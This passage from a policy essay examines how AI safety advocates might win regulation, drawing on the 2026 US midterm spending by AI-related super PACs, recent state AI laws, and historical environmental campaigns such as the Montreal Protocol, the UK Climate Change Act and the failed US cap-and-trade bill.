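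The AI industry's side faced two kinds of opponent. Public First, whose nonprofit arm received $40 million from Anthropic, supports candidates of both parties who favour binding rules for the leading AI companies. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together try to defeat politicians they associate with the industry, so that industry money becomes a liability. By 6 November these opponents together had spent $44.4 million on the elections, compared with $27.9 million by the industry's side.

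Advocates of regulation outspent the industry, but most of their money did not come from a public constituency. Their biggest donor, Anthropic, is itself an AI company. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts both Anthropic and OpenAI among a very small group of companies and wealthy individuals that gave over $180 million to influence policy. Guardrails Alliance comes closer to representing the public, since teachers' unions are among its funders.

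The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York City. Alex Bores, a state legislator who had written New York's AI safety law, was running for Congress, and the two largest networks spent $21.3 million for and against him, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). He lost in June. Bores said the spending had helped raise the profile of AI, but a legislator in another state could easily conclude that writing such a law is politically risky.

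Leading the Future then held back, spending only $7.4 million on general election races by 26 October, when it still had $34 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) attributes the industry's change of tactics to a backlash from both parties.

### Who won and lost

In the general election, Leading the Future gave its heaviest backing to Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". Gage counts two more defeats for the network in competitive races, Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, but Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, regards South Carolina as the only competitive race the network entered.

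Most of the network's winners were in safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) explains how industry funds use such seats to improve their record. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main fund, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

On the other side, the Democrats Public First backed won, including Scott Wiener in San Francisco, who wrote California's AI safety law, but most of the Republicans it backed lost. A Democratic landslide would have produced roughly the same pattern without any money from AI companies. In one Florida district, Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat backed by Leading the Future, beat a Republican backed by Public First.

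Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together have a more striking claim, because all ten candidates they targeted lost. (Their lists total eleven, but Husted was on both.) Nine were Republicans, who may have lost anyway in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 seats in the House. The tenth, Jimmy Gomez, was a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles, so the landslide cannot explain his defeat, but one race is not much evidence.

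The Dirty Dozen campaign of 1970 had a lower success rate, but the case that it frightened Congress is stronger. No landslide helped it, and George Fallon, one of its targets, lost to a fellow Democrat. A congressman who studied the 2026 results could reasonably conclude that Republicans lost because it was a bad year for their party, or that supporting data centres loses votes. He would have less reason to conclude that voters had punished anyone for neglecting the risk of losing control of AI.

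Campaign advertising leaves the same uncertainty. Democrats ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races, according to an analysis quoted in Merchant's *A generative election* (2026). One advertisement in Montana showed the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction. Yet Democrats who featured data centres prominently tended to do worse than those who did not, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). Reason's explanation is that Democrats struggled to stand out because nearly every candidate had turned against data centres. Candidates in difficult seats may also have been more willing to try a new issue.

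### The Senate's vote on state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* describes how Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, reached a compromise with Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter, but withdrew from it within a day. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

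The margin of the Senate vote to remove the moratorium on state AI regulation exaggerates the strength of opposition to it. The moratorium had no chance after Blackburn withdrew her support, and even Cruz, its main advocate, voted to remove it. The best-documented pressure came from 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general, who objected to losing their power to regulate AI. Child safety groups also campaigned against the moratorium, so the public contributed to the result, but AI safety supporters could not have won this vote alone.

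The victory was also insecure, because stopping one bill did not prevent another. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. A software industry association had already cited California's new law as a reason for Congress to adopt a single national framework, according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*.

### Three state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. It also protects employees who report dangers. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stronger bill by Wiener in 2024, even though polls showed public support for it. He then convened a group of experts, whose recommendations shaped SB 53. Expert advice seems to have influenced SB 53 more than public support did. California's AI proposals became weaker between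 the two bills, unlike Senator Muskie's clean air proposals, which became stronger under public pressure in 1970.

Something similar happened in New York. The legislature passed Bores's RAISE Act in June 2025, and in December Governor Kathy Hochul cut it back to resemble SB 53, Transformer reported. From January 2027, the law will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, which is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company covered.

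Illinois went further with SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. It became law two months before Coxon resigned, so the surge of public alarm after the resignation cannot explain it. National support for regulation was already high, but nobody has shown that this support influenced Illinois legislators.

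Public pressure may matter more for keeping these laws than it did for passing them. California and New York rely on their attorneys general for enforcement and give citizens no right to sue companies that break the rules, a right that environmental groups used to great effect in the 1970s. Illinois's audits could partly make up for this by letting outsiders regularly check what companies do. The greater danger is that Congress could override all three laws with a single act. Members would find this harder if voters knew what the laws did, but there is little sign yet that many do.

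### The proposed ban and the new Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, the month of Coxon's resignation. It would outlaw superintelligence, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal department to oversee the technology. The timing suggests that public alarm helped, but Sanders had been interested since at least February, when he met Yudkowsky and Soares. The bill has not become law. In November Casar said that a narrower ban, on AI building better AI (recursive self-improvement), was a priority for the next Congress. Olzak and colleagues found that environmental bills usually did worse when the movement's strongest allies sponsored them, so a ban would probably need sponsors closer to the centre.

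Analysts differ on how much AI influenced the election and what the result will change. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victory partly to voters' anxiety about AI. Hashim thinks AI did not decide people's votes outside some local contests, but that the result may determine what happens to AI. He expects Congress to pass a strong law early in 2027, with compulsory testing and government approval for the most powerful models. The law firm WilmerHale emphasises oversight in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) and expects hearings and subpoenas. Hearings could come before legislation, which is the pattern Johnson and colleagues found for the environment.

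Representative Lori Trahan (2026), a Democrat, argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that voters backed limits on AI and that her party must deliver them before 2028. Democrats may find it hard to agree on what to pass. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, expect the party to divide, because many different kinds of Democrat won.

The Democrats will also have to decide how much to compromise with Republicans. Trahan already has a bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, with the Republican Jay Obernolte. Hashim expects something stronger, partly because such large majorities reduce the need to compromise. But when he wrote, the day after the election, the Democrats looked as if they might have 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 they need for most bills, and Trump would still have to sign any bill they passed. Four Republican senators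 might be enough to pass a law in 2027, but it would probably need the support of many more for future Republican majorities to leave it alone. Some of those votes may be available, since 61 per cent of Republicans favour more regulation.

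## Does a campaign need a mass public, or can experts and insiders win alone?

California's AI safety law owed more to a panel of experts than to public demand, and many advocates still doubt that they need a movement. Environmentalists have campaigned both with and without mass public support. Scientists, lawyers, officials and companies were mainly responsible for the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer and the 1990 American scheme to reduce acid rain. Friends of the Earth won Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 by combining private lobbying with postcards from voters. In 2009 and 2010 the big American environmental groups relied on a deal with business to pass a climate law and failed.

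| Case | What insiders did | What the public did | What lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Scientists, diplomats and chemical companies shaped the treaty | Boycotted some spray cans in the 1970s | Treaty in force, ozone layer recovering |
| US acid rain trading, 1990 | An environmental group worked on the scheme with the White House | Elected a president who had promised action | Law in force, pollution far lower |
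| UK Climate Change Act, 2008 | Campaigners drafted a bill and courted party leaders | More than 170,000 people backed the campaign | Act in force, but the Conservatives promise to repeal it |
| US cap and trade, 2009–10 | Companies and environmental groups negotiated a plan | Supporters saw advertisements, while opponents packed public meetings | Nothing, since the Senate never voted on it |

### Ozone and acid rain

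In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. With help from the Natural Resources Defense Council, they took the warning to the public. At a press conference, they said that losing 10 per cent of the ozone could cause 80,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year in the United States, and they called for a boycott of CFC hairsprays and deodorants. Sales fell, and in 1978 the federal government banned most of these sprays. *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (2025), by the American environmental institute IGSD, charts the effects of both the boycott call and the treaty.

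This activism was easy, since people only had to buy a different deodorant. No mass movement pressed for the treaty itself. Benedick (2005), its chief American negotiator, told the Senate that science and scientists had played a critical role, and that an agreement had seemed unlikely when the talks began.

Companies were important too. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005) describes how leading chemical firms such as DuPont and ICI influenced governments' negotiating positions. DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs in the late 1970s. It identified a substitute in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980, according to Dialogue Earth. DuPont opposed regulation for years, but stricter rules would create a market for the substitute. Maxwell (1997) calls this sort of alliance between environmentalists and industry a coalition of "the green and the greedy". American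 producers had already lost most of their spray-can business at home, so they wanted foreign rivals to face limits as well. The boycott therefore probably helped change what the industry wanted, a decade before the treaty.

The acid rain scheme was even more of an insiders' achievement. Fred Krupp, head of the Environmental Defense Fund, argued in the *Wall Street Journal* in 1986 that environmentalists should work with business instead of only punishing it. He later joined the electricity executive Jim Rogers and George H. W. Bush's White House in backing a trading system for sulphur dioxide, the gas from power stations that causes acid rain. The government limited total emissions and gave each plant allowances. Plants that could cut their pollution cheaply could sell spare allowances to those that could not. Many environmentalists were suspicious, but emissions fell far below projections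 and the cost was lower than expected.

Congress passed the law containing the scheme by 401 to 25 in the House and 89 to 10 in the Senate. The Senate had already approved its first version of the bill when Earth Day's twentieth anniversary drew huge crowds that April. Voters played a part earlier, because Bush had promised in his campaign to act on acid rain. Under Reagan, who had made no such promise, the experts had made no progress for most of a decade.

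A small number of companies could solve both problems, and some of them expected to profit. Neither policy took away anything ordinary people valued, so opponents had little to frighten voters with.

### Britain's Big Ask

Bryony Worthington and Martyn Williams, two campaigners at Friends of the Earth, thought of a climate law while chatting in an office stairwell in late 2004. Worthington was frustrated that the government set targets for distant years and then made little progress towards them. They proposed a legal duty to cut the UK's carbon dioxide emissions by at least 3 per cent every year, and Williams wrote a two-page draft bill. It did not specify how the government should make the cuts, partly to avoid a row over nuclear power.

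*Friends of the Earth as a Policy Entrepreneur*, by Carter and Childs, gives the fullest account of what followed, and Childs helped run the campaign. Friends of the Earth closed many of its other campaigns and launched "The Big Ask" in May 2005 with Radiohead's singer, Thom Yorke. Its local groups lobbied members of Parliament one at a time and found that about 200 postcards from constituents would usually persuade an MP to sign a motion calling for the law. By November 2006 about 130,000 people had asked their MP to support it, and 412 of the 646 MPs had signed.

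The campaigners also lobbied people close to David Cameron, who became Conservative leader in December 2005 and wanted to improve his party's image. That month Gordon Brown, the Labour chancellor, invited environmental groups to Downing Street and encouraged them to mobilise the public, because this would make it easier for the government to act. In September 2006 Cameron appeared with the director of Friends of the Earth to call for a climate bill. David Miliband, the environment secretary, had not been keen on the idea, but he remarked privately that Labour could not be the only party against it. Miliband announced within six weeks of Cameron's appearance that the government would legislate.

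Friends of the Earth then pressed for a stronger bill. It failed to get annual targets, but the government raised the planned cut in emissions by 2050 from 60 to 80 per cent. The act also created five-year carbon budgets and an independent committee to advise on them. On 28 October 2008 the Commons passed it by 463 votes to 3. (The Register (2008) quotes one opponent, Christopher Chope, as speaking of five MPs, a figure that may include the two tellers who counted the votes.)

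The postcards might not have been enough in another year. Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* and an official review of the economics of climate change both came out in 2006. Cameron, Brown and Miliband were competing to look green, much as Nixon and Muskie had in 1970. But the campaign had a bill ready when that competition began, and MPs in every party had already promised their constituents that they would support one.

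The act has survived for 18 years, and in 2019 a Conservative government tightened its target to net zero emissions by 2050. In June 2026 the Commons approved a new target for 2040 by 332 votes to 94 (Ayes and Noes, *How do MPs vote on Environment / Climate?*). The Conservatives and Reform UK opposed it (Holder, 2026, *'A decisive moment'*). The Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, had promised in October 2025 to repeal the whole act, and Ward (2025) criticised that pledge in *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act*. In November 2026 Badenoch told every Conservative candidate to support repeal or stand down (Self, 2026, *Badenoch orders Tory candidates to sign ‘covenant’ on leaving ECHR*).

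Friends of the Earth had largely moved on long before this. It gained about 40 local groups during the campaign, but staff working on other issues wanted their resources back, and its next campaigns were about rainforests and food. Carter and Childs consider this a failure to keep up momentum. Nobody can tell whether a permanent climate campaign would have kept the Conservatives in favour of the act.

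### How the American climate bill failed

American environmentalists hoped to repeat their success with acid rain. Their cap-and-trade bill would have limited greenhouse gas emissions across the economy and let companies trade emission allowances. They expected few votes from Democrats in coal and oil states, so they needed Republican votes and assumed that business could win them. In January 2007 more than two dozen chief executives and the heads of several big environmental groups launched the U.S. Climate Action Partnership, or USCAP, to negotiate a plan.

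They had some reason for confidence. A similar bill had won 48 votes in the Senate in 2008, and both candidates for president that year, Barack Obama and John McCain, supported the idea. On 26 June 2009 the House passed a climate bill by 219 to 212, with eight Republicans in favour. But it needed 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, the procedure that lets a minority block a bill. One compromise after another failed there, and in July 2010 the Democratic leader gave up.

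In *Naming the Problem*, the Harvard political scientist Skocpol (2013) put much of the blame on how environmentalists had built their campaign. She thought the bargaining within USCAP was lopsided from the start. A power company could negotiate a favourable bill there while its trade association lobbied against the same bill in Congress. The environmental groups had no second option, and Krupp had staked his career on deals with business, so the groups kept making concessions, such as free allowances for polluters. The companies did not win the support of a single Republican senator.

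The campaign also had little organised support outside Washington, though it had plenty of money. Al Gore's Alliance for Climate Protection spent $80–100 million a year, and a second group, Clean Energy Works, sent about 200 organisers to 28 states and spent some $50 million on advertising. But Clean Energy Works started only after the House had voted, and most of the money went on vague advertisements about jobs and energy independence. Insiders wrote the bill and expected the public simply to approve of it. In May 2009 only 24 per cent of Americans told the pollster Rasmussen they understood what "cap and trade" meant.

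Their opponents were much clearer, calling the bill "cap and tax" and claiming it would cost a family up to $3,100 a year. That August, members of the Tea Party, a new conservative protest movement, turned up at Democrats' public meetings to denounce both the climate bill and Obama's health reform.

Health reform passed anyway, and Skocpol compares the two campaigns to explain why. A coalition called Health Care for America Now raised $47 million and spent it linking unions, consumer groups and community groups in dozens of states. Each member of its steering committee had to accept a detailed common programme and contribute staff and money. When the Democrats lost a crucial Senate seat in January 2010 and many wanted to retreat, the coalition dropped its demand for a government-run insurance plan, the "public option", but kept pressing members of Congress to pass the rest. Nobody did the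 same for the climate bill when it ran into trouble that spring.

Skocpol's explanation of why the negotiations went badly is convincing, but her comparison with health reform is less so. The Senate insiders she interviewed dismissed the health coalition's efforts, although she thinks the insiders were wrong. More importantly, health reform could pass with Democratic votes alone, whereas 44 House Democrats voted against the climate bill. Local groups can strengthen the resolve of politicians who already want a law, but they would have found it much harder to persuade a senator from a coal state, whose voters expected to pay more for electricity.

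### The recession, the filibuster and the White House

Eric Pooley, a journalist who wrote a history of the campaign before joining the Environmental Defense Fund, replied to Skocpol in Grist's *Why the climate bill failed*. He agreed that environmentalists had failed to anticipate or answer the Tea Party, but thought she gave too little weight to the recession, Obama's decision to put health care first, and well-funded disinformation. Legal Planet's *The Death of Climate Legislation Revisited* (2013) points out that most political analysts had also missed the Tea Party's rise.

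Skocpol replied that the recession hurt health reform too and did not stop the House from passing the climate bill. But the recession probably hurt the climate bill more, because people who fear losing their jobs have more reason to want guaranteed insurance and less reason to accept higher energy prices.

She had a better answer about Obama, which was that he personally helped to find the last House votes for the climate bill, months before he did as much for health reform, and that no speech of his was likely to convert Republican senators. Joe Romm disagreed in Grist. He assigned only 5 per cent of the blame to the bill's supporters, but gave Obama the largest share of that 5 per cent. The argument had started as soon as the bill died. Grist's *Lessons from Senate climate fail* (2010) describes environmentalists blaming the White House, while an unnamed White House official blamed environmentalists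 for bringing no Republican votes.

The Senate's rules are the hardest objection for Skocpol to answer. David Roberts argued in Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap and trade fight* that if there had been no filibuster, or if the recession had come at a different time, the bill would have passed and everyone would have praised USCAP's strategy. Democrats passed the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 through a procedure that avoided the filibuster, which supports his argument. But USCAP knew from the start that it needed 60 votes, and it had no other plan for getting them when business failed to win over Republicans.

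### What insiders have won on AI

President Biden's executive order, the best-known American success of the inside strategy on AI, required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. President Trump could rescind it with just a signature, and he did so on his first day back in office, less than fifteen months after it was issued. By contrast, the Senate approved the ozone treaty unanimously, and ending acid rain trading would require a new law.

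In fairness to the people who worked on the order, Congress was not going to pass a similar law in 2023. Some of their work survived, including a federal AI testing institute that the Trump administration kept under a new name. But an executive order is a poor substitute for a law when the next president might come from the other party and revoke it.

The record on legislation is mixed. California's SB 1047 was a moderate bill that would have required safety plans, outside audits and protection for whistleblowers. Several leading AI companies fought it anyway, and Governor Newsom vetoed it. The three state laws that followed are at least harder to undo than an executive order.

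The ozone treaty is an encouraging precedent for rules of this kind, because only a few companies build the most advanced AI and one of them, Anthropic, already pays for campaigns in favour of regulation. The precedent is less encouraging for a pause. DuPont could sell a substitute for CFCs, but an AI company has nothing comparable to sell in place of more capable AI. Insiders who asked for a pause would be in a position more like USCAP's, bargaining with companies that could accept some of the plan in private and lobby against the rest.

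### Leicht's case against a movement

The most detailed argument against a mass movement is Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, written in September 2025. He thinks AI safety has two assets, experts whom officials respect and a public that sincerely wants regulation, and that a badly run movement could damage both.

Leicht's argument is partly that the right policy keeps changing. If campaigners had built a movement in 2023 around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or a fixed limit on the computing power used to train a model, he thinks those demands would already be unworkable. He also thinks the movement would find it hard to drop them, because its members would see a change of goal as betrayal. Road safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone can see whether deaths are falling, but nobody can see whether the risk of extinction from AI has fallen.

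The environmental cases suggest that the public can support a simple goal while the law leaves the details to experts. Governments have repeatedly tightened the ozone treaty as the science and the substitutes improved, without consumers needing to follow the negotiations. In Britain, the advisory committee's recommendation led the government to adopt the 80 per cent emissions target. An AI movement could ask for a regulator with the power to stop dangerous projects, and let the regulator decide which projects are dangerous.

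Leicht's worry is still partly justified. Friends of the Earth kept demanding annual targets after ministers had rejected them as impractical. Worthington, who had by then joined the government team drafting the bill, thought the demand had become a distraction from her original idea. Carbon dioxide is also much easier to measure than the dangers of an AI system.

Leicht also expects other causes to capture the movement. Few people will march over the technical arguments about losing control of AI, so organisers would have to appeal to fears about jobs, inequality or big technology companies. Those more popular issues might take over, and politicians could then satisfy the demand for regulation with laws that do little for safety. The ballot measures of November 2026 give his prediction some support, since most of them restricted data centres because of local worries.

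Campaigns can avoid capture, however. Friends of the Earth belonged to a coalition of more than 100 groups, from trade unions to churches, but kept control of the Big Ask. This caused some friction with the coalition but kept the demand intact. The American health coalition protected its programme by making members agree to it in advance. Inside campaigns can stray from their aims too, as the environmental groups in USCAP did when they made one concession after another to their business partners.

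A further objection is that a movement paid for by AI safety donors would make real public support look manufactured. Leicht believes the Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws partly because the opposition looked spontaneous. A politician who hears from 5,000 people assumes many more voters agree, unless a foundation recruited them. He adds that senior officials in the Trump administration already dismiss advice they can trace to the field's main funders.

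British MPs must have known that Friends of the Earth had organised the postcards, but they responded because the senders were real constituents. The Tea Party protests had wealthy backers and costly advertising, yet they frightened Congress. Clean Energy Works had money and organisers but achieved very little. Judging by these campaigns, politicians care less about who paid for a campaign than about whether people in their districts have joined it. Leicht's warning should therefore worry AI groups that pay for videos and advertisements but have few local members more than it worries groups with active branches.

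Finally, Leicht fears that protesters will discredit the experts. Most people know little about AI safety, so the loudest activists could define it for them. He accepts that radicals sometimes help moderates, but only when the public can tell the two apart, which may be hard in AI safety because they may share funders. A possible example of the harm he fears is John Sherman, the video producer who wants ordinary people to speak out about AI. Transformer reports that the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, hired Sherman to run its public engagement and parted with him just over two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn the labs down. Sherman said he regretted the words.

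The ozone and British campaigns did not damage their experts in this way. Molina and Rowland called for a boycott, and governments still relied on their science. Worthington went straight from campaigning to drafting the law. But both campaigns were peaceful and fairly respectable, so they don't show what happens when a movement attracts people who talk about arson.

### McCoy's reply

Alex McCoy, who works on left-wing coalitions for the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that Leicht's view was typical of the field's "anti-politics". He expects Congress to deal with AI one way or another, and thinks whichever constituencies have organised by then will shape the law. He thinks Congress will leave out AI safety advocates' concerns if they stay out of politics, and he doubts they can ever match the industry's money unless they ally with groups that have power of their own.

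The climate bill is a warning against assuming that Congress will act one way or another. Congress did nothing in 2010, and 12 years passed before it approved a major climate law. An industry that opposes regulation may be happy with no law at all. Still, a law on AI looks likelier since the November elections than it did when McCoy spoke in the spring of 2026.

His claim about who gets heard is better supported. Senators in 2010 had heard much more from organised opponents of the climate bill than from organised supporters. But being heard does not guarantee that a group gets what it wants. The health coalition helped to pass a law that lacked the public option, the provision it had organised around. AI safety advocates who joined a broad alliance could likewise end up supporting a popular law on jobs and child safety after Congress had removed the rules on losing control of AI.

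Leicht conceded to Transformer that relying on insiders has costs. He sees a huge gap in understanding between the small community of experts and everyone else, and said he had no solution to it.

### Narrow groups with their own members

Leicht recommends many small groups that each speak for a particular set of people, rather than one movement. His example is Encode, an organisation of young people that has campaigned for laws against AI-generated sexual images of children. Unions could do the same over jobs, and artists over copyright. Groups like these already know what they want, so other causes are less likely to take them over, and a scandal in one would do little harm to AI safety researchers.

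A narrow group can also support broader rules, as Encode did when it co-sponsored California's SB 53. The health coalition is also a good precedent, because it consisted largely of unions, consumer groups and community groups that already had members. But its leaders had persuaded those groups to accept a single programme and to keep working after they lost the part they liked best. Leicht's groups would have no such agreement. A union that had won protection for its members' jobs would have little reason to keep campaigning for a rule about superintelligence, and an undecided senator might not hear from any constituents who wanted one.

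## Why did environmental protection become a partisan issue in the United States?

In the 1970s and 1980s, Democrats supported environmental protection somewhat more than Republicans did, but it had many supporters in both parties. By the 2010s, few issues divided the parties as deeply. Heninger, the AI Impacts researcher, thinks environmental campaigners helped to cause the split by choosing allies in only one party. Political scientists and sociologists have attributed it more to party leaders and to companies that stood to lose money. The disagreement matters to AI campaigners because they can choose which allies to work with, but they can't choose who opposes them.

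### How the parties moved apart

The longest record of public opinion comes from the General Social Survey. In the late 1970s, Democrats were about 10 percentage points more likely than Republicans to say that the country spent too little on the environment. Support for more spending then rose in both parties, and in 1990 it was above 70 per cent in each. Over the next twenty years, Democratic support hardly changed, while Republican support fell steeply.

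AI Impacts' *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan* says the partisan gap had closed by the end of the 1980s. According to The Society Pages, a sociology website, the sociologists McCright, Xiao and Dunlap, whose study supplied the figures, concluded that the gap held steady from 1974 to 1990. In both accounts, it grew a great deal afterwards.

The public divided even later on climate change. *The Political Divide on Climate Change* (Dunlap, McCright and Yarosh, 2016) uses Gallup polls to compare the parties from 1997 onwards. That year, 52 per cent of Democrats and 48 per cent of Republicans said the effects of global warming had already begun. In 2008, the gap was 34 points.

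Members of Congress had divided sooner. The League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group founded in 1970, scores each member from 0 to 100 according to how often they vote as environmentalists want. Dykstra's *Keeping score on the environment* notes that in 1980 Newt Gingrich, a Republican, scored 50 and Al Gore, a Democrat, scored 35. The table combines Dykstra's average scores for the House of Representatives with Gallup's results.

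| Measure | Year | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average League score in the House | 1980 | 54 | 37 |
| | 2000 | 77 | 17 |
| | 2019 | 95 | 13 |
| Public: effects of warming have already begun | 1997 | 52% | 48% |
| | 2008 | 76% | 42% |
| | 2016 | 75% | 41% |
| Public: people are the main cause of warming | 2001 | 70% | 53% |
| | 2016 | 84% | 43% |

In 2017 Senate Republicans averaged 1 per cent on the League of Conservation Voters' scorecard, a score that Mother Jones' *Congress Just Got a Whole Lot of F's* (2018) called a historic low. By 2025 the Republican leaders in the House averaged 0 per cent and the Democratic leaders 99, according to the League's *National Environmental Scorecard* (2025). These recent scores exaggerate the split a little, because the League usually leaves out votes on which the parties agree, and in 2025 it also counted votes on nominees whose positions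 it considered anti-democratic. But the gap was already 60 points in 2000, when ordinary Democrats and Republicans still held fairly similar views about global warming.

In 2023 the Pew Research Center asked Americans which of 21 policies should be a top priority for the president and Congress. Democrats and Republicans differed most over protecting the environment (47 points) and dealing with climate change (46 points), and the next widest gap was ten points smaller.

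In 2021 Pew also asked people in 17 rich countries whether they would change how they lived and worked to reduce the effects of climate change. In Britain, France, Spain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore, the left and the right did not differ significantly. The gap between left and right in the United States was almost twice as wide as in any other country. Partisanship alone does not explain this, since people in France and South Korea also report strong conflict between parties.

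The British example is weaker now that the Conservatives want to repeal the Climate Change Act. Six of the seven countries also import nearly all their oil and gas, so they have no large domestic industry with a reason to fight climate policy. The comparison shows that rich democracies can avoid a partisan split, but perhaps not that a big oil producer can.

### Heninger's explanation

Heninger argues that particular people's choices caused the split, and that different choices could have prevented it. He begins with Ronald Reagan, whose record suggests that wanting smaller government did not commit a party to opposing environmental rules. Reagan praised the ozone treaty as a model of cooperation, and his administration helped create the international panel that summarises climate science for governments. In 1992 George H. W. Bush's administration supported the United Nations climate convention,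 which was uncontroversial enough for the Senate to approve without recording individual votes. Margaret Thatcher, who shared much of Reagan's philosophy, called for international action on climate change at the United Nations in 1989.

According to *Environmentalism's Partisanship*, Heninger's short summary of his case, environmentalists and climate scientists sought alliances with Democrats in these years and neglected Republicans who were still receptive. The most important of these Democrats was Gore, who had studied under one of the first scientists to work on global warming. In the early 1980s he led congressional hearings against Reagan's cuts to climate research and got some of the cuts reversed.

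In the summer of 1988, there was drought across most of the country and fires burned in Yellowstone. James Hansen, a NASA scientist, told Congress he was 99 per cent certain that global warming had begun. Environmental groups then made climate change a main cause, partly because it connected much of their existing work. Saving forests, conserving energy and cleaning the air could all reduce carbon dioxide. But Heninger thinks they did not seriously look for a Republican as committed as Gore. In 1992 Bill Clinton chose Gore as his running mate, and the Sierra Club endorsed them.

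Clinton's first attempt at a climate policy went badly. In 1993 his administration proposed a tax on energy, measured in British thermal units (BTUs). Because the tax fell on energy rather than carbon dioxide, nuclear and hydroelectric plants would have paid it although they emit almost none. Solar, wind and geothermal power were exempt. The administration tried to win votes by exempting particular industries, which encouraged others to ask for exemptions too. It eventually settled for a much weaker tax on petrol. Backing the energy tax hurt some members of Congress in the 1994 election, when Republicans under Gingrich won the House for the first time in forty years. Gun owners angry about a ban on assault rifles also helped the Republicans win.

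Meanwhile, the fossil fuel industry was also finding allies. In 1989, oil, coal and manufacturing companies founded the Global Climate Coalition, which spent tens of millions of dollars on advertising and political contributions before it closed in 2001. Conservative think tanks accepted industry money and published reports arguing that the science was uncertain and that action would damage the economy. The Marshall Institute published the first such report from a major think tank in 1991, but these reports became common only in 1996 and 1997. Heninger, writing for AI Impacts, notes that only one conservative think tank regularly promoted climate scepticism as late as 1995, and thinks environmentalists missed an opportunity to win over some of the others.

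The new Republican majority held fewer hearings on climate change and invited about as many sceptics as mainstream scientists. Newspapers, which had mostly reported the scientific consensus, began to present the subject as a debate between two sides.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 deepened the partisan divide. Before the negotiations, the Senate voted unanimously that it would not support a treaty that limited emissions in rich countries but not in developing ones. Gore flew to Kyoto on the last day and helped rescue an agreement with those terms. Clinton signed it but never sent it to the Senate, where it would have needed two-thirds of the votes. His administration had campaigned for the treaty that year, while conservative think tanks campaigned against it. Surveys before and after found no change in the share of Americans who wanted action, but strong Democrats had moved towards the administration's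 policy and strong Republicans had moved away from it.

Heninger's last two causes worked more slowly. Environmental groups first fought over local problems, such as smog in Los Angeles or dams in the Grand Canyon, on which the national parties often had no fixed position. Climate change is a global problem that national leaders argue about, so voters could more easily tell which side their party took.

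The other cause was that environmental groups expanded into other issues. Today they promote liberal positions on many of them and reliably endorse Democrats. Each extra position shrinks the pool of supporters, since fewer people agree with a group about both pollution and abortion than about pollution alone.

### Did the split help environmentalists?

Heninger looked for evidence that environmental campaigning gained more attention or firmer support from becoming one party's cause, and found none. Public support for environmental spending fell as the parties divided. On four questions Gallup asked about global warming, overall opinion was roughly as favourable in 2021 as in 2001. Books mentioned acid rain, deforestation and other environmental problems most often in the early 1990s.

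He also found that Congress passed far more major environmental laws and amendments between the 1960s and the 1980s than in later decades. Similarly, the Senate unanimously approved four environmental treaties in the 1970s and 1980s, but it did not approve four others that the United States signed between 1989 and 2001. Presidents also began to reverse the environmental policies of predecessors from the other party. For example, George W. Bush abandoned the Kyoto Protocol, and Donald Trump withdrew from the Paris climate agreement that Barack Obama had negotiated.

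The swings between presidents are his best evidence, because they follow directly from the division between the parties. The count of laws is harder to interpret, because Congress needed to create a system for controlling air pollution only once and would probably have passed fewer major laws after the 1970s anyway.

The overall polls also understate the change among Democrats. Between 2010 and 2018 the share of Americans who called climate change a top priority for government rose from 28 to 46 per cent, according to *Climate Change in the American Mind*. It rose by 27 points among Democrats, who accounted for most of the increase, and by 7 among Republicans. Partisanship may therefore have made climate change matter more to Democrats, which helps to explain why they spent so much of their brief majority in 2022 on a climate law. But Republicans began to dismantle that law three years later.

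### Problems with Heninger's account

Heninger offers little direct evidence about what environmental groups chose to do. The main figures in his history are Gore and Clinton, politicians with their own reasons for acting. He does not show that the groups turned Republicans away, and some of them clearly did not. The Environmental Defense Fund was working with Bush's White House on acid rain in 1990, when environmentalists are supposed to have neglected Republicans. The League of Conservation Voters still gave about a fifth of its federal endorsements to Republicans when its former head, Gene Karpinski, started there.

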